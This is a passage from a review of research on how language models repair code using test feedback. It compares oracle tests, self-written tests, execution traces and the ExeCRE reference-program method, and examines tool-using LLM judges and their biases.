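| The same, with a request to diagnose the fault first | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

The smallest model solved 56.6% of the tasks at the first attempt. With repair using test output, it solved 12.2 points more than that, but 6.1 points fewer than with fresh attempts. Verma attributes this shortfall to anchoring. Models that saw their failed program returned nearly the same code in 33–68% of retries, compared with 2–14% when they started afresh. At 7 billion parameters, the shortfall was no longer statistically significant.

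Test output made no measurable difference over the bare notice in that study, but *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) found that it could help even smaller models. İşcan took 290 cases in which eight earlier attempts had all failed. Fresh attempts solved 26 of them, retries with only the failed code solved 8, and retries with the code plus facts from its execution solved 26. The execution feedback offset the harm of seeing the failed code but gave no advantage over starting again.

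Larger models seem to benefit more from repair. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, compared five-attempt repair with five fresh programs on HumanEval. Repair solved more problems with Llama 3.3 70B (93.3% against 90.9%) and Llama 4 Scout (89.6% against 86.0%), the same number with Qwen3 32B, and fewer with Llama 3.1 8B (76.8% against 79.9%). Each gap is only a few problems. The fresh programs also used random sampling while the repairs did not, so the feedback may not explain the whole difference.

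### Diminishing returns over rounds

Across the seven models Arimbur tested, the first two repair rounds produced 76–95% of the gain from four rounds. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 86.6% to 95.7% on HumanEval in the first round, and the next three rounds together added 0.6 points.

The type of feedback can matter more than the number of rounds. In a separate experiment by Dai and colleagues, models given failing tests repaired an average of 50.3% of the SWE-bench Verified programs after one round, 55.2% after two and 56.8% after three. Models given only the notice repaired 49.4% after three rounds, less than after one round with tests. With explanations from the critic that had seen the solution, they repaired 60.5% after one round, more than after three rounds with tests.

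Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, modelled the decline in effectiveness over repeated debugging attempts as exponential. The effectiveness of attempt *t* is E(t) = E₀e^(−λt), where E₀ is the initial effectiveness and λ the rate of decay, so it halves every ln 2/λ attempts. On HumanEval, λ was 0.46 for Qwen2.5-Coder and 1.33 for GPT-3.5, giving half-lives of 1.5 and 0.5 attempts. Most models lost 60–80% of their effectiveness within two or three attempts. Adnan and Kuhn recommend clearing the conversation at that point and starting again from the task.

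The model fixes the easiest faults in the first rounds and is left with harder ones, so this decline doesn't prove that the feedback gets worse. In Verma's experiments, about half of the total gain came by the second retry, whichever method the model used.

Further rounds of revision can also break a correct program. In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) forced Qwen2.5-7B to keep revising 30 HumanEval programs, whether or not they already worked. When the model received test output from the current program, 82.0% were correct after one revision but only 67.3% after two. Stopping when oracle tests pass would avoid this loss. In another experiment, Qwen2.5-14B received correct programs along with test failures from an earlier, faulty version. It broke 34 of 135, compared with 4 of 135 when it received the current program's test output.

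### Is explanation still the bottleneck?

Recent models can often work out why code is wrong from raw test output, though this probably remains difficult for harder code. *Is Agentic AI Ready for Real-World Hardware Engineering?* (2026) reports that the coding agent Claude Code resolved 38.6% of 511 hardware-engineering tasks without feedback. It resolved 84.0% after reading a simulator's log, with no explanation of the log, and making at most one more edit. The study did not compare this with a second attempt without the log, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempt.

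On easier tasks, a strong model may hardly need feedback. *Closed-loop evaluation of LLM agents for embedded software development* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 increasingly detailed test feedback. The model succeeded in 13 of 15 runs with no feedback, 15 with only pass or fail results, and 14 with full details. A weaker 35-billion-parameter model succeeded in 4, 8 and 10 runs under the same conditions.

Knowing the cause of a failure still matters when the error message doesn't reveal it. In Arimbur's tests, models repaired about 77% of errors caused by undefined names, which the message identifies, but on HumanEval they repaired only about 45% of failed assertions, where the program runs but returns the wrong result. Asking Llama 3.3 70B to explain the bug before fixing it raised its gain over two rounds from 6.7 to 11.0 points. The size of that effect is uncertain because the model's first-attempt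 scores also varied by up to 3 points between runs.

In *Trace2Eval* (2026), whose models include GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, coding agents improved their work on a second pass, but improved it substantially more when given specific diagnoses of its faults. *CodeTracer* (2026) found that agents kept gathering relevant information on tasks they failed, but often did not use it to make correct changes.

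None of these studies repeats the human experiment with a 2026 model, so they cannot show how much remains of the 19-point gap between GPT-4's explanations and human ones.

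## Tests written by the model itself

The models in most of these repair experiments received oracle tests, but programmers writing new code often have none. A model can write its own tests from the task description, but a wrong expected output can make a correct program fail.

Some earlier methods that used model-written tests still relied on an oracle somewhere in the loop. Reflexion took its feedback from the model's own tests, for example, but used hidden oracle tests to decide when a program needed repair. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, took the oracle out of the loop and used it only to score the results. Their procedure has three steps:

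1. The model reads the task description and writes a program and ten tests, each with an input and an expected output.
2. The software runs the program on the tests and stops if it passes all ten.
3. If any test fails, the model receives feedback and revises the program. The loop then returns to step 2, for at most two revisions.

The feedback was either a bare notice that the program was wrong or a report of the failing input, the expected output, and the actual output or error message.

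### Oracle tests and self-written tests compared

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two open models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved after two rounds. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ add many more tests to the original HumanEval and MBPP benchmarks.

| Model and benchmark | First program | Oracle tests, details | Own tests, bare notice | Own tests, details |
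|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | 87.8 | 92.1 | 86.6 | 85.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, HumanEval+ | 89.0 | 94.5 | 86.6 | 79.3 |
| Llama 3 70B, HumanEval+ | 73.8 | 81.7 | 69.5 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, HumanEval+ | 81.7 | 84.1 | 79.3 | 75.6 |
| GPT-4o, MBPP+ | 76.5 | 83.1 | 77.5 | 76.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, MBPP+ | 77.0 | 86.0 | 76.2 | 75.4 |
| Llama 3 70B, MBPP+ | 71.2 | 78.6 | 68.3 | 63.8 |
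| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, MBPP+ | 70.6 | 74.3 | 69.8 | 69.0 |

Details from oracle tests raised every score, but no score rose with details from the model's own tests. Claude lost the most on HumanEval+, where it solved about 16 fewer of the 164 tasks with its own tests and about nine more with oracle tests.

The scores with oracle tests are probably close to an upper limit, because the oracle tests seem to come from the same extended suites that graded the final programs. Claude gained 9.0 points on MBPP+ but only 1.6 on the original MBPP tests, so it must also have revised programs that already passed the original tests.

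### One wrong test is enough

To find out how reliable the self-written tests were, Chen and colleagues ran each benchmark's reference solution on the test inputs and compared its outputs with the expected ones. On HumanEval, 89.8% of GPT-4o's expected outputs were right. But a program has to pass all ten tests, so a single wrong expected output can cause a correct program to be rejected. Only 59.1% of GPT-4o's test suites had no wrong expected outputs, compared with 56.7% of Claude's and 44.5% of Qwen's.

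If GPT-4o's errors were independent, about 34% of its suites would be entirely right (0.898^10). The actual share is much higher, so the errors must cluster, with several wrong tests for some problems and none for others. Flawed suites contained about 2.5 wrong tests on average. This pattern would be expected if the model sometimes misunderstands a problem and repeats the mistake across tests. Writing more tests would not correct that kind of error.

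In an example that Chen and colleagues use to illustrate their method, a program fails a test despite returning the correct output, because the test is wrong. The task is to rotate the digits of a number to the right by a given shift, or to reverse them if the shift is greater than the number of digits. For 12345 and a shift of 6, the program correctly returned 54321, but the test's expected output was 51234, the result of a plain rotation.

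This program does have a bug, though, because it also reverses the digits when the shift equals the number of digits. For 12345 and a shift of 5, it returns 54321 instead of 12345. None of the three tests printed with the example tries that shift. The failed test therefore flags a faulty program only by accident, and its details point to the reversal rule for large shifts, which the program handles correctly. A model that followed those details would break working code, while a model given only a notice of failure could still look for the bug elsewhere.

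In most of these experiments, giving the model details of a failed test did more harm than telling it only that the test had failed, although Dai and colleagues found that details of failing oracle tests helped. The details are useful only if the test's expected output is correct.

### When most failures are false alarms

Wrong tests do the most damage when most programs are already correct. Suppose, for illustration, that a correct program fails its tests 41% of the time, roughly the share of GPT-4o's HumanEval suites that contained an error, and that a faulty program fails 90% of the time. The table compares 1,000 programs from a benchmark where 92% are correct with 1,000 from one where 46% are.

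| | 92% correct | 46% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs that fail | 377 | 189 |
| Faulty programs that fail | 72 | 486 |
| False alarms as a share of all failures | 84% | 28% |

The tests are equally good in both columns, but their precision is lower where faulty programs are rare. The two percentages match GPT-4o's first-attempt scores on the original HumanEval tests and on LiveCodeBench. Chen and colleagues took 450 contest problems from LiveCodeBench.

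They also measured how GPT-4o's first programs did on the tests it wrote itself. The first two columns of numbers are percentages of all programs, and the last is calculated from them.

| Benchmark | Correct but failed | Faulty and failed | False alarms as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 33.5 | 9.8 | 77 |
| MBPP | 24.9 | 15.3 | 62 |
| LiveCodeBench, all | 32.4 | 51.8 | 38 |
| LiveCodeBench, easy | 56.6 | 8.8 | 87 |
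| LiveCodeBench, medium | 28.0 | 64.6 | 30 |
| LiveCodeBench, hard | 6.0 | 91.4 | 6 |

(One sentence in the paper has false alarms outnumbering real faults on the medium and hard problems. The charts show the opposite, and the paper's argument depends on the opposite.)

These counts fit GPT-4o's results. On HumanEval+, where more than three quarters of the failures were false alarms, its score fell with either kind of feedback. On LiveCodeBench, the score rose from 46.0% to 49.1% after two rounds with the bare notice, and to 48.0% with details. The largest gain was on the medium problems, where one round with the bare notice raised the score from 33.1% to 41.1%.

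The illustration doesn't show that the tests also get worse as problems get harder. GPT-4o's tests rejected 38% of its correct programs on HumanEval and 70% on LiveCodeBench. On the hard LiveCodeBench problems, no correct program from any of the four models passed that model's own tests.

On the medium problems, GPT-4o's tests rejected 93% of its programs. A program that failed had a 30% chance of being correct, barely lower than the 33% for all programs. Failing the tests was therefore almost no evidence that a program was faulty. Feedback that a program was wrong was usually accurate only because most of the programs were wrong. Telling the model to try again on every medium problem might have worked about as well, but the main results include no such run.

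Passing was more informative than failing. On HumanEval, 96% of GPT-4o's programs that passed its own tests were correct, compared with 88% of all its programs. On the medium problems, 69% of the programs that passed were correct, but only 7% passed. A model's own tests could therefore help someone pick out programs that are likely to be right, even where the failures are a poor guide to what needs fixing.

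#### Why other models lost ground on hard problems too

Whether a round of revision helps depends on how often the model repairs faulty programs and breaks correct ones, as well as on the share of false alarms. If a share *f* of all programs are faulty and fail the model's tests, and a share *c* are correct and fail them, the change in the score is *fr* − *cb*, where *r* is the chance that the model repairs a faulty program and *b* is the chance that it breaks a correct one. The round helps only if *r/b* is greater than *c/f*.

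For GPT-4o on HumanEval, *c/f* is 33.5/9.8, so a repair had to be at least 3.4 times as likely as a breakage. On LiveCodeBench, a repair had to be only 0.63 times as likely as a breakage, and GPT-4o met that threshold.

Conditions were even more favorable for Llama on LiveCodeBench, where only 26% of its failures were false alarms and a ratio of 0.36 would have been enough. Its score still fell from 30.2% to 27.8% with the bare notice. Llama could rarely solve the harder problems even when correctly told that its program was wrong, and it damaged many of its correct answers to easy ones. One round of detailed feedback cut its score on the easy problems from 72.3% to 56.6%.

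Qwen also lost ground overall with both kinds of feedback. Claude finished at its starting score of 55.8% with the bare notice and fell to 49.3% with details. GPT-4o was the only one of the four models to gain overall on LiveCodeBench from its own test verdicts.

### Feedback without expected outputs

The models were much better at writing test inputs than at predicting outputs. On HumanEval, 97.6% of GPT-4o's inputs were valid. Chen and colleagues therefore tried feedback that keeps the inputs and discards the predicted outputs.

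The software divides the run into blocks of statements that always execute together, and records the values of the variables before and after each block. For the digit-rotation program, the trace would show the number stored as the text "12345", a digit count of 5, and the shift. The model receives the input and this trace but no pass or fail result, so it has to compare the program's steps with the task description to decide whether anything is wrong.

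A wrong expected output can't mislead a model that never sees expected outputs, but the input still has to trigger the bug. The digit-rotation program behaves correctly with a shift of 6, so a trace of that run would not reveal its mistake, which appears only when the shift equals the number of digits.

This table gives scores after two rounds, averaged over HumanEval+, MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench. All three kinds of feedback use the model's own tests, but the trace uses only their inputs.

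| Model | First program | Bare notice | Details | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.1 | 71.1 | 70.0 | 71.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.9 | 72.9 | 68.0 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 58.4 | 55.2 | 52.9 | 58.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 62.7 | 61.3 | 58.9 | 63.6 |

Traces gave the best average for every model, mostly because they did less damage. Compared with the first program, two models gained about a point or a little more and two lost slightly. On LiveCodeBench, all four models improved by 0.5 to 1.6 points, or roughly two to seven problems each, though GPT-4o did better there with the bare notice than with the trace.

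Chen and colleagues conclude that traces hold significant promise. They give good evidence that traces avoid harm, but weaker evidence that traces help find bugs. The main comparison has no run in which the model only reread its program, so it is unclear how much the variable values contributed. A model that receives no verdict may also simply change fewer of its programs. Chen and colleagues add that the method depends on how well a model reasons about code, so newer models might benefit more from traces.

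### Tests that share the program's mistake

Few programs in these experiments had bugs that the tests missed. On HumanEval, 2.4% of GPT-4o's programs were faulty but passed the tests it wrote, which is about a fifth of its faulty programs. The models wrote their tests from the task description, and tests written from the code are likely to miss more bugs.

In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), models wrote unit tests after reading a faulty program. On average, only 2.98% of the tests failed on the faulty version and passed on the corrected one, as a useful test should. The models also wrote many more tests that treated the bug as intended behaviour, passing on the faulty version and failing on the corrected one, than they did after reading the corrected code.

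Hiding the code does not help if the model has misunderstood the requirement. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) examined repairs to programs after a software library changed. A model that misread the release note tended to write tests that agreed with its misreading. On 23 tasks of this kind, tests by Qwen3-8B accepted 13.2% of its wrong repairs, while tests from a separate writer with the same instructions accepted 2.6%.

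The experiment doesn't support a rule that a model should never test its own work. The models' tests accepted 16.1% of the wrong repairs when each model tested its own, and 18.7% when the models tested each other's. The test writer's skill seems to have mattered more than its independence. Coding agents that work on whole repositories can also write tests that pass on a wrong patch.

### ExeCRE: choosing a program to supply the expected outputs

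Another remedy is to compute the expected outputs instead of predicting them. For many contest problems, a model can write a slow program that tries every possibility. Such a program is often easier to get right than a fast one, and its output on small inputs can serve as the expected value. But this program may also be wrong, in which case its tests raise false alarms.

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ExeCRE*, estimate which reference program to trust by comparing many of them:

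1. The model writes ten slow reference programs for the same problem.
2. It also describes the allowed inputs, including their types, ranges and dependencies, and the software generates hundreds of random inputs to match.
3. The software runs every reference program on every input and records whether its output agrees with the most common one.
4. A statistical model uses these agreements to give each program a reliability score between 0 and 1.
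5. If the best program scores at least 0.95, its outputs become the expected values for new tests. If none does, the model works only with the public tests that come with the problem.

If a simple vote replaced the statistical model in step 4, several wrong programs could outvote the right ones. Dong and colleagues give the example of a coupon that is valid if the subtotal is at least 25 and the customer buys at least three items. Programs A, B and C are correct, D and E wrongly require a subtotal above 25, and F and G wrongly require more than three items.

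| Input | A, B, C | D, E | F, G | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtotal 25, 5 items | valid | invalid | valid | valid |
| Subtotal 40, 3 items | valid | valid | invalid | valid |
| Subtotal 25, 3 items | valid | invalid | invalid | invalid |

On the last input, both mistakes produce the same wrong answer, which wins the vote four to three. Averaged over the three inputs, the correct programs score 13/21 and the others 11/21, so voting hardly separates them.

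ExeCRE uses the Dawid–Skene model, a 1979 method for estimating the error rates of several observers when the true answers are unknown. ExeCRE treats the programs as the observers and doesn't assume that the majority is right. It starts with a guess about which inputs the majority can be trusted on, uses that guess to estimate how often each program errs, and then uses those error rates to improve the guess. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates settle.

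In the coupon example, the majority may have been right on the first two inputs and wrong on the third. Programs A, B and C fit this pattern on all three inputs. Each of the other patterns in which the majority was wrong only once fits just two programs on all three inputs, so the statistical model favours A, B and C.

The reliability score is α = p₁π₁₁ + p₀π₀₀, where p₁ is the estimated share of inputs on which the majority is reliable and π₁₁ is the chance that the program agrees with the majority on those inputs. Similarly, p₀ is the estimated share on which the majority is unreliable, and π₀₀ is the chance that the program disagrees with the majority there. A program can therefore score well even if it disagrees with the majority on some inputs, as long as the majority is unreliable on them.

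#### Results on newer models

Dong and colleagues tested ExeCRE on 182 LiveCodeBench problems from January to May 2025. The correction methods they compared it with included ConTested, which has the model revise its program and about ten self-written tests together, and TextGrad, which has the model critique and rewrite its program without tests. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over five runs.

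| Model | First program | ConTested | TextGrad | ExeCRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7 | 55.6 | 69.9 | 72.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.5 | 43.6 | 52.6 | 55.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 27.4 | 16.2 | 31.5 | 32.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3 | 7.7 | 19.4 | 21.0 |

ConTested lowered every model's score, so self-written tests could still do harm with a model as recent as GPT-5.2. However, the original version of ConTested relied on a stronger model or a person to correct the tests, while Dong and colleagues had each model correct its own.

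ExeCRE had the best overall score with all four models, but it beat TextGrad by only 1.0 to 2.9 points. Some of its improvement over the first program may come from the public tests, which are oracle tests, and the comparison has no run with only those tests to check this. GPT-5.2 may have seen some of the problems, because its training data extends past their dates. Qwen and Llama can't have seen them, and they still gained about 5 points over their first programs.

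ExeCRE also raises far fewer false alarms. With GPT-5.2, TextGrad gave feedback on already correct programs for an average of 113.2 of the 182 problems, ConTested for 104.6 and ExeCRE for 14.0. GPT-5.2's first program was correct on about 114 problems, so TextGrad must have criticised nearly all of the correct programs. TextGrad still raised the score by 7 points, which means that the model usually kept its correct programs working despite the criticism. Unnecessary feedback takes time and can lead the model to break correct programs, but the drop in false alarms overstates how much ExeCRE improves the final programs.

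#### When the reference programs agree on a mistake

With GPT-5.2, 88.5% of the reference programs that ExeCRE adopted were correct. The figure was 69.1% for Qwen and 50.1% for Llama, so a weak model's references remain unreliable even after this selection. Asking the model directly whether a reference was correct produced fewer references, but more of them were right. With DeepSeek-V3.2, 94.2% of the references chosen this way were correct, compared with 86.5% for ExeCRE. However, the model approved a reference for only 29% of the problems, while ExeCRE adopted one for 51%.

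The Dawid–Skene model assumes that the programs make their mistakes independently, which is doubtful when one language model writes them all. To test this, Dong and colleagues looked at 233 cases in which at least one reference program was correct and at least one was wrong. When all the wrong programs behaved identically, ExeCRE adopted a wrong one in 10.2% of cases, about as often as when they differed. The researchers take this as evidence that shared mistakes do little harm.

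This evidence is limited because the cases with identical mistakes had an average of only 1.9 wrong programs out of about ten, so the correct programs were usually a large majority. The analysis also leaves out problems where every reference program was wrong. If all ten programs implemented the same misreading of the requirement, they would agree on every input and receive a high score, and ExeCRE would build its tests from that misreading.

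The method also needs programs that it can run many times on small random inputs. Contest problems suit this well, but Dong and colleagues did not test the method on whole repositories, where a program may depend on files, databases or earlier actions.

They adapted it to GSM8K, whose programs take no input, by changing the numbers written into each program and checking whether the different solutions still agreed. This could expose a wrong method on a variant of the problem. If no program was reliable enough, the model answered without code. Accuracy rose from 90.3% to 93.0% for Qwen and from 75.2% to 78.9% for Llama, though the option to answer without code may account for some of the gain.

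## Judges that search and run code before comparing two answers

A judge is a critic whose output is a score or a choice between two answers. AI developers use judges to rank models and supply preferences for training. Choosing between two programs can be easier than deciding whether one is correct, because the judge can look for an input on which their outputs differ. If one median function returns 3 for [1, 2, 3, 4] and another returns 2.5, they can't both be right. The judge still needs an oracle to tell which is wrong.

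Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave judges the same kinds of tools as CRITIC, web search and a code interpreter. The researchers, from the University of Cambridge and Apple, built a system with four steps:

1. A language model answers a few set questions about each answer, such as whether it "might benefit from running code". Its replies determine which of three tools the software uses: a fact-checker, a code checker or a mathematics checker.
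2. Each selected tool examines the two answers separately and writes a report on each.
3. The model reads the original request, both answers and the reports, and chooses the better answer.
4. If no tool suits either answer, the software skips steps 2 and 3 and uses the choice of an ordinary judge. If the tools suit only one of the answers, it picks one of the two routes at random.

Because the tools examine one answer at a time, the code checker doesn't search for an input on which the two programs disagree. The model also has little freedom in how it uses the tools. Earlier prototypes gave it more freedom, but Findeis and colleagues found those prototypes unreliable.

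The table gives the percentage of pairs in which a judge chose the answer labelled as better, so guessing would score about 50. The simple prompt only asks which text is better. ArenaHard is a widely used judge whose long prompt has the model write its own answer before comparing the other two.

| Task and ordinary judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers, GPT-4o, simple prompt | 63 | 81 |
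| Long factual answers, GPT-4o, ArenaHard | 78 | 80 |
| Competition programs, GPT-3.5-Turbo, simple prompt | 31 | 71 |
| Competition programs, GPT-4o, ArenaHard | 38 | 72 |
| RewardMATH, GPT-4o, simple prompt | 75.4 | 92.8 |
| RewardMATH, GPT-4o, ArenaHard | 87.9 | 92.6 |

### Checking facts one claim at a time

The fact-checker adapts SAFE, a 2024 method for checking long answers with Google. SAFE resembles an earlier method, FActScore. *SAGE* (2025) describes FActScore as splitting a text into single facts and checking each against Wikipedia.

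One answer in the test data says of the Leaning Tower of Pisa that "the final design included nine stories". The fact-checker would handle it as follows:

1. The model splits the answer into separate facts and ignores anything that a web search can't verify.
2. It rewrites each fact so that it makes sense alone. Here, "the final design" would become "the final design of the Leaning Tower of Pisa".
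3. It searches the web for the fact, with up to three searches by default.
4. It reads the results, decides whether they support the fact, and marks the fact as true or false.

The final judge then receives a list of facts, each marked with a tick or a cross. The other answer in this pair gives the tower eight storeys, and the dataset labels that answer as better.

The fourth step has no option for a fact that the search neither supports nor refutes. The system also relies on the model to interpret the search results and doesn't separately check whether a page is reliable. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) describes how this kind of checking can fail. In one case, SAFE rejected a true claim because Google's snippets left out the context that supported it. In another, repetitive and misleading snippets led it to accept that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy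 Award nominations. A rival method made one search, read the top five results more carefully and reached the right verdict.

To test their fact-checker, Findeis and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write two answers to each of 100 questions, then changed one to three names, dates or numbers in one of the answers. Three human annotators without special expertise compared the answers and could declare a tie. When they chose one, they picked the unaltered answer 76.8% of the time. The GPT-4o judges with tools scored 80–81%.

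Search raised the simple judge's score by 18 points. ArenaHard, which used the same model without search, scored 15 points more than the simple judge. The two differ only in the prompt and in how the software reads the verdict, so a better prompt produced most of the gain that the tools did. With tools, the judge scored only two points more than ArenaHard, or about two pairs in 100. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) likewise describes judges of code as sensitive to the choice of model, the task format and the prompt.

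In the ArenaHard row with tools, the system fell back on the ordinary judge, which uses ArenaHard's long prompt, for only 2.2% of the factual pairs and even fewer of the competition programs. It decided almost every pair with its own short prompt, so the main experiment doesn't show how well the long prompt would work together with the fact-checker's report.

### Competition programs and a bias towards GPT-4's code

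The code checker uses OpenAI's code interpreter. Its prompt describes the program as a student's work and includes instructions to think of unit tests and run code to verify the program. The final judge receives only the checker's last conclusion, so it has no access to the outputs and can't detect a badly chosen test.

For the coding test, Findeis and colleagues took 310 competition problems from APPS that came with a correct solution. They had GPT-4 attempt each problem until it produced a program that failed the benchmark's tests, then paired that program with the correct solution.

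The code checker did not receive the benchmark's tests, so it had to write its own. But the example problem in the paper includes two sample inputs with their correct outputs, which the checker could use as tests.

Tools raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's score from 31% to 71% and ArenaHard's from 38% to 72%, the largest gains in the study, but the starting scores are suspiciously low. The ordinary judges chose the correct program in only 26–42% of pairs. A judge that couldn't tell which program worked would score about 50%, so something was making them favour the wrong one.

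Findeis and colleagues suggest self-enhancement bias as an explanation, meaning that a model tends to favour text that resembles its own. All the judges were OpenAI models, and GPT-4 had written every wrong program, while the correct ones came from the dataset's existing solutions. In the printed example, the correct solution names its variables a, b, c and d and replaces Python's built-in input function with its own. GPT-4's program is shorter and more conventional, so a judge that went by style could easily prefer it.

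*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that judges favour their own wrong answers, particularly on tasks they are bad at, and that reasoning at length before giving a verdict reduces this bias. Competition problems were hard for the models in this experiment, so a strong bias would be unsurprising.

The pairs can't establish that bias is the cause, however. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) divides a judge's bias towards its own answers into two parts:

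Bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP)

Acc is the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer is better. ILSP is how often the judge prefers its own answer when that answer is worse, and LSP is how often it does so when that answer is better. The first term measures undeserved preference for the judge's own answers, and the second measures the judge's failure to recognise when its own answers are better.

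If GPT-4's programs count as the judges' own, Acc is zero for the APPS pairs, because GPT-4's program is always wrong. The second term is then zero, so the bias equals ILSP, which was between 58% and 74%. A judge could get a high value because it always favours GPT-4's style or because it finds unusual competition code hard to follow. Pairs in which GPT-4's program was correct and the other was wrong would help to separate these explanations, but the dataset has none.

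Both judges started below chance, which also exaggerates the benefit of the tools. Random guessing would have accounted for 19 of GPT-3.5-Turbo's 40-point gain and 12 of ArenaHard's 34-point gain. The tools did more than cancel a bias, since both judges finished more than 20 points above chance. But the final judge still saw both programs, so GPT-4's style may still have influenced it, and the code checker's own verdicts could have been more accurate than the final choices.

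*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using model-written answers on both sides of each pair. Its 5,352 pairs cover writing code, repairing it and predicting the correct output for a test, and the labels come from oracle tests or known outputs. None of the 26 judges tested ran the code. Models that reason at length did much better than the rest, and one with 8 billion parameters beat specially trained judges of up to 70 billion.

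The judges' accuracy still varied with the order of the two answers and with which model had written them, so authorship can affect a judge even when neither answer was written by a human. An interpreter might help a newer judge less than it helped the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judges in the APPS experiment, which were not reasoning models. Testing reasoning judges with and without an interpreter, on pairs like those in CodeJudgeBench, would give a better estimate of how much it helps.

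### Harm on easy programs, mixed results in mathematics

The code checker made judges less accurate on easier programs. For pairs based on HumanEval, ordinary judges using GPT-4-class models already chose correctly more than 97% of the time. With tools, accuracy fell by up to 9 points. Findeis and colleagues think the code execution may have added noise.

This would fit the results for self-written tests, which were most harmful when most of the programs were already correct. The HumanEval pairs also covered several programming languages, and the interpreter may not have run some of them properly. The reported figures are averages across languages, so they don't show whether this happened.

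In mathematics, the tools helped on one hard dataset and not on another. RewardMATH pairs a correct solution with a wrong one for each of 483 problems. The results there resembled the factual ones, in that the better prompt alone accounted for 12.5 of the 17.3 points that the simple judge gained from tools. But the tools also raised the ArenaHard score from 87.9% to 92.6%, a clearer improvement than on the factual answers.

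The other dataset contained 116 GSM8K problems that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly. The judges with tools reached only about 56%, and ArenaHard without tools scored higher than all of them.

One of these problems shows why running code may not settle which answer is better. A lemon tree costs $90 to plant and earns $7.50 a year after expenses. How many years will it take before the owner starts earning money? One answer divides 90 by 7.5 and gives 12. The other adds a year, because after 12 years the owner has only recovered the cost. The dataset counts 13 as correct. An interpreter can confirm the division, but both answers got that right, so the judge must decide whether breaking even counts as starting to earn money.

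### When the judge picks the wrong tool

In general use, a judge also receives answer pairs that none of its tools can help with. Findeis and colleagues tested their system on general chat and safety questions from RewardBench, a standard collection of answer pairs. The system fell back on the ordinary judge for 73.9% of these pairs, and its overall score dropped by at most about 2 points.

The researchers then inspected 30 pairs from this set on which the system had used tools and chosen wrongly. In 9 of them, it had used the wrong tool. For example, the better response to a dangerous request was a refusal, but the system checked the facts in both responses and chose the more accurate one. In 18 of the 30, the ordinary judge was also wrong, so the tools had failed to correct an existing weakness. Six pairs belonged to both groups. The sample contained only general questions, so it can't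 explain the losses on HumanEval, and the proportions may be quite different for code.

Findeis and colleagues also tested GPT-4o with direct access to the code interpreter and web search, but without their procedure for selecting tools and collecting reports. Scores did not improve noticeably on any of four datasets, including APPS. With the ArenaHard prompt, the model often failed to follow the required output format, so the software couldn't read its choice. At least for GPT-4o, the gains depended on the procedure as well as on the tools.

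Newer models may need less guidance. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) let judges decide when to use tools, without an elaborate procedure. The judges had to decide whether an AI agent had completed a task, such as changing a database or editing a spreadsheet, and could inspect the result directly. Tools raised their average F1 score (which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1) by 0.13, to 0.72. The judges with tools used GPT-5-mini, at a low reasoning setting, and DeepSeek-V3.2. Tools suit these tasks well because the agent's record may not show the database's final state. None of the tasks involved choosing between two programs.

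Even recent judges don't all benefit from tools. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared five judges that carry out explicit checks, some with tools, on three common benchmarks and found "uneven agentic gains". The survey notes that these benchmarks mostly measure preferences between answers, and calls for tests of how reliably a judge gathers evidence.

### Themis, a judge trained to use tools

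All of these systems use existing models without further training, but an earlier judge, Themis, was trained to use tools. Li, Chai and colleagues built it from Vicuna-7B, a small open model (*Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling*, 2023). Themis is a reward model, meaning it gives each answer a numerical score that can guide another model's training.

Before scoring an answer, Themis decides whether to use one of seven tools, including a calculator, a code interpreter and Google search. It reads the output of any tool it calls, then writes a short rationale. It learned this process from examples that GPT-4 helped write. It also learned to score the better answer in each pair above the worse one. The loss for this part of the training is −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the better and worse answers, and σ converts their difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks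 as r₁ − r₂ increases.

On code, Themis chose correctly in 188 of 189 pairs (99.5%), while the same model trained without tools scored 88.4%. But the correct programs and their test cases came from HumanEval and MBPP, and Li and colleagues had selected wrong programs that failed those tests. The code tool also needs test cases for each problem. Running them shows which program is correct, so the near-perfect score is weak evidence of how well Themis would judge code without tests.

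Search gave less consistent results. When Li and colleagues trained Themis on all the tools together, it scored 64.9% on the Google search questions, compared with 72.4% for the model without tools. When they trained it on search alone, it scored 76.1%, compared with 65.1%. They blame the varied sources of the search data, especially Reddit. Also, the labels in this dataset record which answer people preferred, perhaps for reasons other than accuracy.

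Li and colleagues also altered some tool outputs to see whether Themis relied on them. In one example, they changed the weather report for New York from sunny to raining, so that "sunny" became the wrong answer. Themis usually changed its preference to match the altered outputs. This shows that it used the evidence, but it also means a faulty tool could mislead it.

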